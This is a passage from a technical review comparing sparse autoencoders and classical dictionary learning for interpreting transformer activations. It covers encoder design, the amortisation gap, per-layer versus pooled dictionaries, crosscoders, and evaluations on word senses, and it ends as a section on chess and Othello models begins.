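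Their autoencoder has separate encoder and decoder matrices, and it subtracts a learned bias from each vector before encoding and adds it back after decoding. They chose it over stronger algorithms partly because stronger algorithms might find features that the transformer itself cannot use. They trained it on 8 billion activation vectors, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues had used, and found that more data made the features sharper. They regularly checked for dead features and reset them to match vectors that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly.

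### Ratings across the whole activation range

Bricken and colleagues divided each feature's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from all of them, to avoid relying on top-activating examples. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated the examples without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. His ratings reflected how specific his explanation was, how well the examples fitted it and whether it agreed with the tokens the feature made more likely.

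A single rater, who was also an author, scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 0 for neurons, meaning he could not form a hypothesis, and 12 for feature intervals. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sampling corrects a fault in the 2021 evidence, but it is unclear how far other people would agree with his ratings. The explanations also fitted intervals with low activations less well, so some features may have additional meanings when they activate weakly.

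Features were also easier to interpret than neurons in two automated tests. In the first, Anthropic's language model Claude wrote a description of each feature or neuron, then used it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features. In the second, Claude judged from the description whether a feature or neuron would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, while guessing would give 50%.

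### Causal tests and a second model

The most detailed case is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at strong ones. The feature is inactive on some Arabic tokens, such as the prefix "al-", where another Arabic feature is active instead.

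No single neuron matches this feature. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction has sizeable entries for 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative, so NMF could not have learned it.

Bricken and colleagues then changed the feature inside the model. Setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. When they gave the model the numbers 1 to 10 in order and fixed the feature at its highest observed value, the model produced text that matched the feature's meaning. Results were consistent for features that respond to Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. They said they had picked these features because simple rules can identify the relevant text. The tests resemble the one Yun and colleagues ran on "left", with a rule in place of the annotators'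 labels, but they also show that the features affect the output.

To test whether patterns in the text alone could produce interpretable features, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the model's weights and trained a new dictionary on the resulting activations. Many of its features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would. However, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported broadly similar quality metrics for random and trained transformers.

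Anthropic also trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random start and learned a dictionary for it. For each feature in the first model, the researchers found the feature in the second whose activations correlated most closely with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way, and the Arabic feature had a match at 0.91. Part of the gap may arise because each feature had about 4,000 possible matches and each neuron only 512. Even so, most features are not accidents of one training run. It is less clear whether they would recur in a model with a different design or different training text, because the paper compares them only informally with features from earlier studies.

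Replacing the neuron activations with their reconstructions raised the model's loss 21% as much as removing the feed-forward block did, so the reconstructions kept 79% of the block's benefit to the model's predictions. The largest dictionary kept 94.5%. These figures cannot be compared directly with the rise in perplexity for Pythia, because a reconstructed residual stream replaces everything the later layers receive, whereas the feed-forward block is only one contribution to the residual stream.

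Larger dictionaries also divided features more finely. One feature responded to base64 text in the dictionary with 512 features, compared with three in the one with 4,096 and many more in the one with 16,384. Of the three, one responded more to letters, another to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not expected the model to make. They suggested that a small dictionary may summarise a larger set of true features, in which case choosing the exact number of entries would matter less than Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had assumed in 2022.

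## Solving for sparse codes or predicting them with an encoder

In 2021 Yun and colleagues found the sparse code for each activation vector by running 1,000 iterations of FISTA, an optimisation algorithm. The sparse autoencoders of 2023 instead compute the code with an encoder, which consists of one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Both approaches minimise nearly the same objective and rebuild vectors from a linear dictionary, so the encoder is the main difference, and even it has the same form as FISTA's first step.

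### The first step of the solver

FISTA is a faster version of an algorithm called iterative shrinkage, or ISTA. It starts with a code of all zeros and repeats the update

α ← ReLU(α + η(Φᵀ(x − Φα) − λ))

The term x − Φα is the part of the vector that the current code leaves unexplained. Multiplying it by Φᵀ gives its overlap with each direction, and η (eta) is the step size. In the first step α is zero, so the update reduces to

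α = ReLU(η(Φᵀx − λ))

This is a ReLU layer. Cunningham and colleagues' encoder is ReLU(Mx + b), and the rows of M are the feature directions, so M is the same matrix as Φᵀ. If η is 1 and every bias is −λ, the two formulas are identical. A sparse autoencoder with tied weights therefore has the same form as sparse coding stopped after one step.

During training, the autoencoder learns a separate bias for each feature, whereas the solver uses the same λ for all of them. The autoencoder also learns a dictionary that works well with one-step codes, while Yun and colleagues fitted their dictionary to codes from a solver run to convergence.

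### What the later steps do

The earlier example dictionary, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), shows how stopping early can give a worse code. For x = (1.2, 1.6) and λ = 0.1, sparse coding returns (0, 0, 1.9), so only the third direction is active. The encoder's raw scores are the overlaps of x with the three directions, which are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. One step with η = 1 subtracts λ from each score and gives (1.1, 1.5, 1.9), so all three directions are active. Their weighted sum is (2.24, 3.02), which is almost twice as long as x.

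The first two directions score highly only because they overlap with the third. The solver corrects this because each later step updates the weights using the part of the vector that the current code has not yet explained. As the third direction accounts for more of the vector, less remains for the other two, and the penalty pushes their weights to zero. Researchers call this explaining away. Here it takes about 100 steps of plain iterative shrinkage with η = ½, because replacing the first two directions with the third lowers the penalty only slightly at each step.

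A one-step encoder has no such feedback, so it has to rely on its biases to keep directions off. With biases of −1.2, −1.6 and 0, it returns (0, 0, 2) for this input, which rebuilds x exactly. The input (1, 0) has raw scores of 1, 0 and 0.6. The first direction equals this input, but its bias keeps it off, and the encoder returns (0, 0, 0.6). Sparse coding returns (0.9, 0, 0). No choice of biases works for both inputs, because the first direction would have to be off at a score of 1.2 but on at a score of 1.

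An encoder with its own matrix, like the one Anthropic trained, can do better because the row that detects a feature no longer has to equal the direction that rebuilds it. The row for the first feature could be (1, −0.75), which scores 1 on the first direction and 0 on the third. The third feature is harder to detect because its direction lies between the other two, so any linear score that is positive on (0.6, 0.8) must also be positive on (1, 0) or (0, 1). A bias can help, for example by turning the feature on only when the two coordinates add up to more than 1. The feature is then correctly off for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and on for (1.2, 1.6), but it also turns on for (2, 0), which is only a stronger case of the first feature. Training can therefore reduce the encoder's errors on common inputs but cannot eliminate them for all inputs.

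Solving the problem exactly can also miss the true features. Suppose the vector (1, 1) is the sum of one unit each of the first two directions. The exact code with the lowest penalty instead uses 0.25 of the first direction and 1.25 of the third, for a total weight of 1.5 rather than 2. The best code under the objective is the true code only if the features are sparse enough and their directions are far enough apart.

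### Learned encoders before 2023

In 2008 Koray Kavukcuoglu, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and LeCun, who later co-authored the BERT dictionary, introduced predictive sparse decomposition for images. They added a third term to the sparse coding objective, the squared distance between the code and an encoder's prediction of it. During training, a solver found codes that balanced all three terms, and the dictionary and encoder both learned from those codes. After training, the encoder alone supplied the codes. Kavukcuoglu and his co-authors reported that these codes gave better object recognition accuracy than exact sparse coding. The sparse autoencoders of 2023 used no solver, so their encoders learned only from the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty.

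Karol Gregor and LeCun went further in 2010 with LISTA (learned ISTA). They turned a small, fixed number of shrinkage steps into the layers of a neural network and trained its matrices and thresholds to reproduce the solver's codes. Because each layer receives the previous layer's code, LISTA can do some explaining away. The encoders of 2023 were simpler, with only one layer.

Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey's k-sparse autoencoder of 2013 replaced the penalty with a limit. It keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. This avoids the shrinkage that the penalty causes. With k = 1, it picks the third direction for (1.2, 1.6) and the first for (1, 0), so it handles both inputs, which no choice of biases could do. With k = 2, it would wrongly keep the second direction too for (1.2, 1.6), so the result depends on choosing k well. As O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) recount in *Compute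 Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, OpenAI researchers revived this design in 2024 and trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

### The case for a simple encoder

The most obvious advantage of an encoder is speed. Each FISTA iteration multiplies by the dictionary twice, once to rebuild the vector and once to compute overlaps with the dictionary elements. Running 1,000 iterations therefore takes about 2,000 matrix multiplications per vector, compared with one for an encoder of the same size. Yun and colleagues processed about 40 million vectors in two days. At that rate, the 8 billion vectors that Bricken and colleagues used would have taken more than a year on the same graphics card.

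Recent studies have applied solvers to models with about 2 billion parameters. Barez and colleagues write that solving for every vector does not scale to modern language models, which may be true of the largest ones.

Bricken and colleagues gave two further reasons for choosing an autoencoder. They had tried several classical methods and found that standard dictionary learning had "significant issues with overfitting", meaning that the dictionary described the training vectors well but not new ones. They also considered very large datasets necessary for a model trained on varied text, and an autoencoder could readily use such datasets.

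Their other reason was that an iterative algorithm might be "too strong". If only a long optimisation can extract a feature, the feature may be present in the activations but play no part in what the model does next. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and a transformer is certainly not doing this as it runs. The autoencoder's encoder, by contrast, is much like the transformer's feed-forward layers.

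Estimates in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) suggest how much such a feature could matter. For a model with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, they calculate that a nonlinear algorithm could recover the concepts from about 920 dimensions, while a linear one would need about 20,000. By these figures, which leave out constant factors, a typical hidden state of 4,096 dimensions is large enough for the nonlinear algorithm but not the linear one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues take this as a reason to use stronger algorithms. Researchers at Anthropic are concerned that the next layer of the transformer may have the same difficulty as a linear algorithm, because it also starts with a linear operation.

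O'Neill and colleagues reply that the restriction to simple encoders is too strict, because a transformer's activations result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. This argument is stronger for a deep model, whose later layers can process a feature in several steps, than for Anthropic's one-layer transformer, where the feed-forward activations lead straight to the output. A direct test would change features inside the model that a solver finds but an encoder misses, and measure whether the model's predictions change as expected.

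### The amortisation gap

Statisticians call it amortised inference when one learned function predicts the answer for every input, because the computation used in training is spread over all later uses. The amortisation gap is the accuracy lost compared with solving for each input separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) treats a sparse autoencoder as amortised sparse coding, and notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

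O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-layer encoder always has a gap if a model stores more features than it has dimensions and at least two can be active at once. This holds even when a better algorithm could recover every code exactly. Suppose a model stores 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, and a table has one row for each feature, showing the encoder's 1,000 scores before the ReLU when that feature is present alone at a strength of 1. In each row, the correct feature must score 1, and the others must score zero or less so that the ReLU removes them.

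Suppose the first two features are present together. The encoder's scores are linear, so the first feature's score is 1 plus its score when only the second is present. The total must still be 1, so the added score must be zero. The same applies to every pair, so the table must have ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Such a table has rank 1,000, since no row is a combination of the others. But the encoder computes all its scores from 200 numbers, so the table's rank cannot exceed 200, and no such encoder exists.

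The proof leaves out biases, although O'Neill and colleagues state that the result extends to them. It also requires the encoder to recover every allowed combination of features exactly. Earlier researchers had proved that ReLU autoencoders can recover most codes if the codes are random and training starts close to the true dictionary, but these autoencoders could still fail on some combinations. Networks with several layers, such as LISTA, avoid the limit. The theorem therefore shows that a gap exists, but not whether it is large enough to matter in practice.

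O'Neill and colleagues tested the methods on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between its codes and the true ones. When every method was given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-layer encoder. Starting from the autoencoder's codes and improving them with a solver gave the highest score. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the others on the codes, and its dictionary directions were about 10% closer to the true ones than the autoencoder's.

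They then trained three kinds of dictionary on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of web text. Each dictionary had 16,896 features for the stream's 768 dimensions. To score interpretability, they had GPT-4o describe 500 random features from each dictionary and used a second copy to test the descriptions on new examples.

| Method for finding the code | Reconstruction error | Active features per token | Dead features | Median F1 of descriptions |
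|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer encoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Encoder with a hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative solver, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The encoder with a hidden layer had a lower error, fewer active features and much better descriptions than the one-layer encoder, although twice as many of its features were dead. This is good evidence against the idea that only simple encoders give interpretable features. The solver's results are harder to judge because it used about half as many features per token as the one-layer encoder, which partly explains its higher error. O'Neill and colleagues also say they had not optimised it for an experiment of this size. The test did not measure whether GPT-2 uses any of the features, so it does not resolve Anthropic's concern.

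*The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* links the gap to several known faults, including dead features and the splitting of one feature into several. It argues that sharing one encoder across all inputs inherently conflicts with finding the best code for each one.

### Whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault

If the encoder were the only problem, researchers could keep an autoencoder's dictionary and use FISTA to find better codes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known directions, withholding certain combinations of features from training. For example, the training data might include the first and second features together, and the second and third, but never the first and third. An encoder that has learned which features usually occur together may fail on the missing pair, whereas a solver solves for each input's code from scratch.

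FISTA recovered the codes almost perfectly for up to 10,000 features when given the true dictionary. A classifier using these codes was about 97% accurate on the withheld combinations, so the problem was solvable. But replacing an autoencoder's encoder with FISTA, while keeping its dictionary, barely improved the codes, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong.

The solver was more useful during training, where Yun and colleagues had used it. In a 47-dimensional test with 100 features, 10 of them active at a time, dictionary learning with FISTA raised the correlation with the true codes from about 0.5 to about 0.98 once it had 1,000 training vectors. More data did not close the gap for the autoencoders. The low score with few vectors may come from the kind of overfitting that Anthropic reported, in which case more data could fix it.

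However, the advantage disappeared in larger problems. With 5,000 features, the directions learned with FISTA had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones, and the codes were about as poor as the autoencoders'. Language models probably have far more than 5,000 features, so the results on small problems are weak evidence of which method would find the true features of a real model.

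For real models, Barin-Pacela and colleagues could compare the codes only by how useful they were for another task. They trained classifiers on eight sets of labelled text, including product reviews, news stories and short biographies. The dictionaries had 2,048 features for Pythia-70M and 16,384 for Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google.

| Average accuracy of classifiers using | Pythia-70M (%) | Gemma-2-2B (%) |
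|---|---|---|
| Codes from dictionary learning with FISTA | 92.38 | 95.79 |
| Codes from a sparse autoencoder | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| Hidden states without a dictionary | 92.21 | 95.62 |

The FISTA codes beat the autoencoder on all eight tasks for Gemma, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. The advantage for Pythia is tiny, and FISTA did not improve much on the hidden states themselves in either model. The tasks did not withhold any combinations of concepts, so they did not test the case where solvers should help most. The experiment shows that solving for each code is practical with 16,384 features on a model far larger than BERT base. But the results don't establish that the resulting directions are easier to interpret, because a classifier can combine many directions that have no clear meaning individually.

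### DB-KSVD

*DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026) scaled up K-SVD, a classical algorithm from 2006. Like the 2021 method, it alternates between updating the codes and the dictionary, but it limits the number of active directions instead of penalising their weights.

DB-KSVD finds a code by matching pursuit, which picks the direction with the largest overlap, subtracts that direction's contribution from the vector, and repeats on what remains. For (1.2, 1.6) in the earlier example, it picks the third direction, which leaves no remainder. For (1, 0), it picks the first. The k-sparse rule also gets both inputs right, but matching pursuit recalculates the overlaps after each choice, so a direction that has become redundant no longer scores highly.

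To update a direction, K-SVD collects the vectors that use it, subtracts the contributions of all other directions, and replaces the direction with the one that best fits what is left. Valentin and colleagues made this much faster by storing the overlaps between directions, updating many directions in parallel and working on batches of data. Their version learned 4,096 directions from 2.6 million hidden states of Gemma-2-2B in about 8 minutes on a large cloud server. They estimated that ordinary K-SVD would have needed over 30 days.

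They evaluated the dictionaries with six measures from SAEBench, a public set of tests for sparse autoencoders. With 4,096 directions on Gemma, DB-KSVD beat the standard ReLU autoencoder of 2023 on every measure except automated interpretability and one setting of a classification test. It was also competitive with newer autoencoders on every measure except interpretability. Results for Pythia-160M were similar.

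The image results allow a closer comparison of the DB-KSVD and top-k autoencoder dictionaries, because Valentin and colleagues used matching pursuit to find the codes for both. They trained 4,096 directions on two sizes of DINOv2, an image model. The classification test measures how well one feature identifies a kind of object.

| Measure, with 32 active directions | Small model, autoencoder | Small model, DB-KSVD | Larger model, autoencoder | Larger model, DB-KSVD |
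|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.812 | 0.875 | 0.794 | 0.817 |
| Classification from one feature | 0.915 | 0.851 | 0.932 | 0.893 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.723 | 0.817 | 0.797 | 0.802 |

DB-KSVD reconstructed the vectors more accurately, and on the smaller model its directions were easier to describe. The autoencoder was better at giving a kind of object its own feature. For someone looking for meaningful directions, this matters more than a small gain in reconstruction accuracy.

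Valentin and colleagues suspect that DB-KSVD's interpretability scores were lower on text because many of the directions it learned from Gemma were nearly parallel. When they trained the directions in groups, fitting each group to what the earlier ones had left unexplained, the directions were less alike and the scores improved. The signs of the weights may also have contributed. About half of DB-KSVD's weights on the image data were negative, so one direction could represent two opposite things.

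Valentin and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders find strong solutions, since a completely different algorithm reached similar scores. They suggest that both methods may be close to the best possible for problems of this size, but the tests could also be too insensitive to detect a difference. Their runs don't show how the methods compare on much larger dictionaries. In one theoretical model they cite, the number of vectors needed to identify a dictionary grows with the square of its size, so going from 4,096 directions to a million could require about 60,000 times as much data.

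## One dictionary for all layers or one for each layer

In 2021, Yun and colleagues pooled BERT's layers into one dictionary, while Cunningham and colleagues later trained a separate dictionary for each layer of Pythia. Cunningham and colleagues described the 2021 method as dictionary learning on all residual stream layers at once. This is accurate about where the vectors come from, because BERT's hidden states are the running vectors to which its layers add their updates. Unlike Pythia, however, BERT rescales those vectors after every addition. This weakens the 2021 argument for pooling and changes what a factor's weight means at different depths.

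### Normalisation in BERT and Pythia

BERT's rescaling step, called layer normalisation, brings the coordinates of a vector to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one before applying its learned multipliers and offsets. The original transformer applied it after each addition, with a formula that *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) gives as

x ← LN(x + F(x))

Here LN is the normalisation and F(x) is the update from one part of a layer, either its attention or its feed-forward block. BERT follows this design, whereas GPT-2 normalises only the input to each part, as *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) sets out. Pythia also normalises only the inputs:

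x ← x + F(LN(x))

With this second formula, normalisation never directly changes the residual stream, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) points out in a study of a chess-playing network. Pythia's hidden state is therefore exactly the running sum that Yun and colleagues had in mind, whereas BERT rescales its sum twice in each of its 12 layers.

For example, suppose a token's vector starts with a weight of 1 on direction A, and two updates each add a weight of 1 on a new direction at right angles to the others. In Pythia, the weight on A stays at 1. In BERT, if we ignore the learned parameters and assume each normalisation rescales the vector to length 1, the first normalisation divides the vector by √2 and reduces the weight on A to 0.71. The second reduces it to 0.5, although neither update added anything along A.

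The example supports Yun and colleagues' view that early factors fade as new features join them, because a weight in BERT measures something like a feature's share of the vector. A falling curve therefore does not show that later layers suppress the feature. The same feature would have a flat curve in Pythia, so curves from the two models cannot be compared directly.

The learned multipliers can change a vector's direction, while dividing the vector by a number does not. If the multipliers were 1 and 0.5 for two coordinates, the direction (0.6, 0.8) would become (0.6, 0.4), a turn of 19 degrees. Applying them again would bring the total to 35 degrees. This example is deliberately uneven, but BERT applies 24 sets of multipliers. One fixed dictionary entry can match a contribution through all of them only if the combined turn is small.

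The argument for training one dictionary on all layers is therefore stronger for Pythia, where an early layer's contribution to the running sum keeps its direction and size unless a later layer cancels it. But a later layer could still write the same concept in a different direction, and the layers after it could use that direction instead.

BERT's layers are easier to pool in one respect, because normalisation keeps their vectors at similar lengths. In models like Pythia, the vectors grow with depth because the last one accumulates the output of every block, as *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) points out. An error of 10% on a vector of length 10 adds 1 to the squared error, while the same relative error on a vector of length 100 adds 100. A dictionary trained on the pooled vectors without correcting for length would therefore mostly describe the late layers.

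### What each design can show

A shared dictionary lets researchers follow one direction through the model without further work, but its limited set of directions has to fit every layer. Vectors from early layers mostly represent the token and its position, while those from later layers represent more of the context.

Separate dictionaries can adapt to each layer, but researchers then have to match entries across dictionaries by comparing their directions or the tokens that activate them. Cunningham and colleagues had to trace the links in their parenthesis circuit by removing features one at a time. Matching is also unreliable because two training runs on the same vectors can produce different dictionaries.

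Separate dictionaries also duplicate features that persist across layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model in which two features persist through five layers and a third, computed from them, appears in the last three. Five separate dictionaries would need 13 entries for these three features. Most arrows in a diagram of how the features affect one another would then connect a feature to its own copy in the next layer.

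### The pooled design returns

Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one sparse autoencoder on the residual stream vectors from every layer of a model in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. They worked mainly with five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and checked their results on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Like Yun and colleagues, they treated each layer's vector for a token as a separate training example. They used a billion tokens of text, which gives about six billion vectors for the six layers of Pythia-70M, compared with the 40 million or so that Yun and colleagues used in 2021.

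Their autoencoder is k-sparse, with 32 active features for each vector. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, or 32,768 for Pythia-70M. They standardised the vectors and measured error as a share of each vector's variance, so that the long vectors of late layers would not dominate the total error.

On Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M, autoencoders trained on a single layer did best on that layer, but the pooled autoencoder, trained on all layers, performed comparably and was more consistent across layers. It left between 8% and 11% of the variance unexplained on the five Pythia models. Replacing a layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.57 on average. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rise in perplexity from 25 to 40 at layer 2, which is equivalent to a rise in loss of 0.47, although the two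 experiments differ in layers and sparsity. Training the pooled autoencoder took about as much computing as training a separate one for every layer would have.

Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in all later layers. To test this, they measured the share of each feature's activation on a token that falls at each layer, and used those shares to calculate the variance of the layer number. The variance is zero for a feature active only at layer 3, and 2.9 for one whose activation is spread evenly over six consecutive layers.

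They calculated the variance both for single tokens and for many tokens together, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 5 on another. The variance is zero for each token alone but 2.25 for the two together, because the average layer is 3.5 and each token is 1.5 layers away from it.

Over 10 million tokens, the typical feature was active at a wide range of layers. The variance of its layer was between 54% and 88% of the variance for all features combined, and this percentage was generally higher in larger models. It would be zero if each feature were active at only one layer. But the variance for a single token was only about 1% to 10% of the feature's overall variance. A feature with 90% of its activation at one layer and 10% at the next has a variance of 0.09, or 3% of the variance for an even spread over six layers. So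 on any one token, most features were active at a single layer or nearly so, and that layer changed from token to token.

The rule that keeps only 32 features may exaggerate this. If a feature ranks 30th at one layer and 35th at the next, it appears to switch off, even if its score has hardly changed. Another possible explanation is that the dictionary contains a separate copy of the same feature for each layer. Lawson and colleagues looked for pairs of features with very similar directions and found few compared with an artificial dictionary they had filled with noisy copies. This makes near-identical copies unlikely, but the test would miss copies whose directions differ a lot between layers.

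Lawson and colleagues also tried to correct for changes in representation from layer to layer. They used the tuned lens, a 2023 method that learns a linear map to convert each layer's vectors into something closer to the last layer's coordinates. They applied these maps before the encoder and expected features to stay active over more layers. On single tokens the activity spread out somewhat, but the variance over many tokens fell to between 37% and 41% of the total. They concluded that these changes between layers are a significant obstacle to finding meaningful features.

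### Smooth curves and single tokens

These results seem to conflict with the 2021 claim that BERT carries a strong early feature through to its last layer, but smooth importance curves are weak evidence for that claim. The largest weights behind an importance score can come from different texts at each layer. Suppose a factor reaches a weight of 8 on a thousand tokens at layer 4, on another thousand at layer 6 and on a third thousand at layer 8. Its importance curve is flat, although the factor is active at only one layer on any one token. Smooth curves are thus compatible with what Lawson and colleagues found.

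Plotting a factor's weight on the same token at successive layers would give better evidence. Yun and colleagues came closest to this in their test on "left", but they did not link the factor's weight on an occurrence of the word at one layer to its weight on the same occurrence at the next.

The 2024 results do not disprove the 2021 claim for BERT. BERT was trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, while Pythia was trained to predict the next word. Yun and colleagues' dictionary was probably also much smaller. A dictionary with a few hundred or a few thousand entries has to reuse them at many layers, while one with tens of thousands has room for features that suit one or two layers. Repeating the single-token measurement on BERT with dictionaries of several sizes would help to separate the effect of dictionary size from that of the model.

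### Letting directions change

Lindsey and colleagues, at Anthropic, dropped the assumption that a feature keeps the same direction across layers. Their crosscoder reads a token's vectors from all layers and produces one sparse code, then rebuilds every layer's vector from that code, using a different direction for each feature at each layer. It therefore identifies a feature across layers by the tokens on which it is active, rather than by a fixed direction as a pooled dictionary does. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a substantially lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, but it needed about twice as much compute to reach a given loss. Most features' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the feature remained strong. If that is typical, a pooled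 dictionary will tend to lose track of a feature or split it among several entries.

A crosscoder gives each token only one code for all layers, so it cannot show how a feature's activation changes with depth. Lawson and colleagues abandoned a similar design partly for this reason. A crosscoder feature may also depend on fewer layers than it seems to. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that a feature's directions have similar lengths at many layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively determine whether it is active. The paper proposes making each feature's directions share a common structure and hiding random layers during training. It reports that these changes raised scores on a classification test by 10 to 30 points on four models, and that the modified crosscoders beat separate autoencoders, which ordinary crosscoders had not done.

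### Encoding only what each layer adds

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, kept a separate dictionary for each layer but removed what an earlier layer already predicts. They chose a few layers and fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from each chosen layer to the next. The later dictionary describes only the remainder:

r = h₂ − (Ah₁ + c)

Here h₁ and h₂ are a token's hidden states at the two layers, A is a matrix and c is a constant vector. If a feature has direction f at the first layer, the map predicts direction Af at the second. A feature can therefore change direction or strength between layers without a new dictionary entry. The map could also account for BERT's learned multipliers, but not for the division by a different number for each token.

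Poduval and colleagues tested four layers of Pythia-1.4B, with 65,536 features per layer. Their reconstructions explained less variance than those of ordinary autoencoders (78% to 86%, against 82% to 90%), but preserved more of the model's behaviour at every sparsity level. With 320 active features per layer, they replaced all four layers with reconstructions computed from the original hidden states, and the loss rose only from 2.26 to 2.40.

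In a harder test, each replacement affected the input to the next. Ordinary autoencoders did better in this test with few active features, and ReSAE did better with 160 or 320. On Gemma-2-9B, where every run used 160 active features, ReSAE roughly halved the increase in loss, from 1.6–2.4 to 0.7–1.1.

Part of this gain may come from using more active features. ReSAE rebuilds a late layer from its own active features and those of the earlier chosen layers, so the fourth chosen layer can draw on four times as many as an ordinary autoencoder with the same limit. ReSAE's features were more useful for classifying text from a handful of features, but on Pythia, ordinary features were usually better for removing an irrelevant clue from a classifier without harming the rest. Poduval and colleagues compared ReSAE only with ordinary autoencoders trained on single layers, so they did not establish whether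 it is better than a pooled dictionary or a crosscoder.

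## How dictionary features fare in later tests

The 2021 and 2023 papers both claimed that learned directions match concepts a person can name. From 2024, researchers tested this claim on word senses, board games, artificial data, networks with random weights and practical tasks. They tested sparse autoencoders rather than Yun and colleagues' BERT dictionary, so their results apply to the 2021 paper only where it relied on the same kind of evidence.

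### Word senses

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether different uses of a word activate different features, as Yun and colleagues had done for "left", but with many words. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences from Word-in-Context, a public data set in which both sentences of a pair contain the same word and each pair is labeled according to whether the word's meaning is the same. In one pair, "space" means the place where astronauts walk in the first sentence and the gap between someone's teeth in the second. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs.

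For each sentence, they recorded which feature activated most strongly on the shared word. A dictionary is correct on a same-meaning pair if the top feature is the same in both sentences, and on a different-meaning pair if it differs. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. They applied the test to three autoencoders released by other researchers.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Same meaning, same top feature (%) | Different meanings, different top features (%) |
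|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 66 | 94 | 38 |
| Pythia-70M | 51 | 72 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52 | 74 | 30 |

Even for GPT-2, two different meanings of a word had the same top feature in 62% of cases. The results for Pythia and Gemma were close to chance, but the word list may suit those models less well because Minegishi and colleagues chose words that are single tokens in GPT-2's tokenizer.

They also trained their own autoencoders on layer 4 of GPT-2. Accuracy rose from 60% with about 6,000 features to 67% with about 49,000, and a dictionary twice as large did no better. These autoencoders had an advantage because their training text, like the test, came from Word-in-Context. They were also not very sparse; the standard one had 531 active features per token in a 768-dimensional space. JumpReLU, a newer activation function that sets every value below a threshold to zero, reconstructs vectors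 better than ReLU but did worse on this test. With one setting, nearly every same-meaning pair shared a top feature, but only half of the pairs that shared one had the same meaning, so the top feature carried no information about the sense.

Minegishi and colleagues compared parts of GPT-2 by specificity, their term for the share of different-meaning pairs whose top features differ. Specificity rises from about the sixth of the 12 layers onwards. Within layer 4, it is much higher for the attention output than for the feed-forward block or the residual stream. The researchers concluded that deeper layers and attention help to separate meanings, which is plausible because a transformer uses attention to bring in neighbouring words.

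However, the paper notes that a dictionary whose top feature was random would have a specificity of almost 100% but an accuracy of only 50%. The attention features scored lower than the others on F1, which is reduced when the same meaning has different top features. Accuracy was no better at layer 6 than at layer 4 (64% against 66% with about 25,000 features). The evidence that later layers separate senses better is therefore weak.

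These results are evidence against the idea that a 2023-style dictionary gives each sense of a word its own feature. But the test is strict, because a feature for the right sense can be active without being the strongest. Yun and colleagues' test of factor 30 was easier, since they already knew that it responded to "left" and fitted a cut-off to labelled examples. Berend's system added up evidence from every active direction, so it can be possible to identify a sense from a sparse code even when the largest entry alone is not enough.

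### Chess and Othello

No one has a full list of the features that a dictionary for ordinary language should contain. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) therefore used two small transformers trained on chess and Othello games. The models' input was only lists of moves, but earlier studies had used linear probes to recover the positions of the pieces from the models' hidden states. Researchers can check features against the board, for example by testing whether a feature is active exactly when there is a knight on f3.

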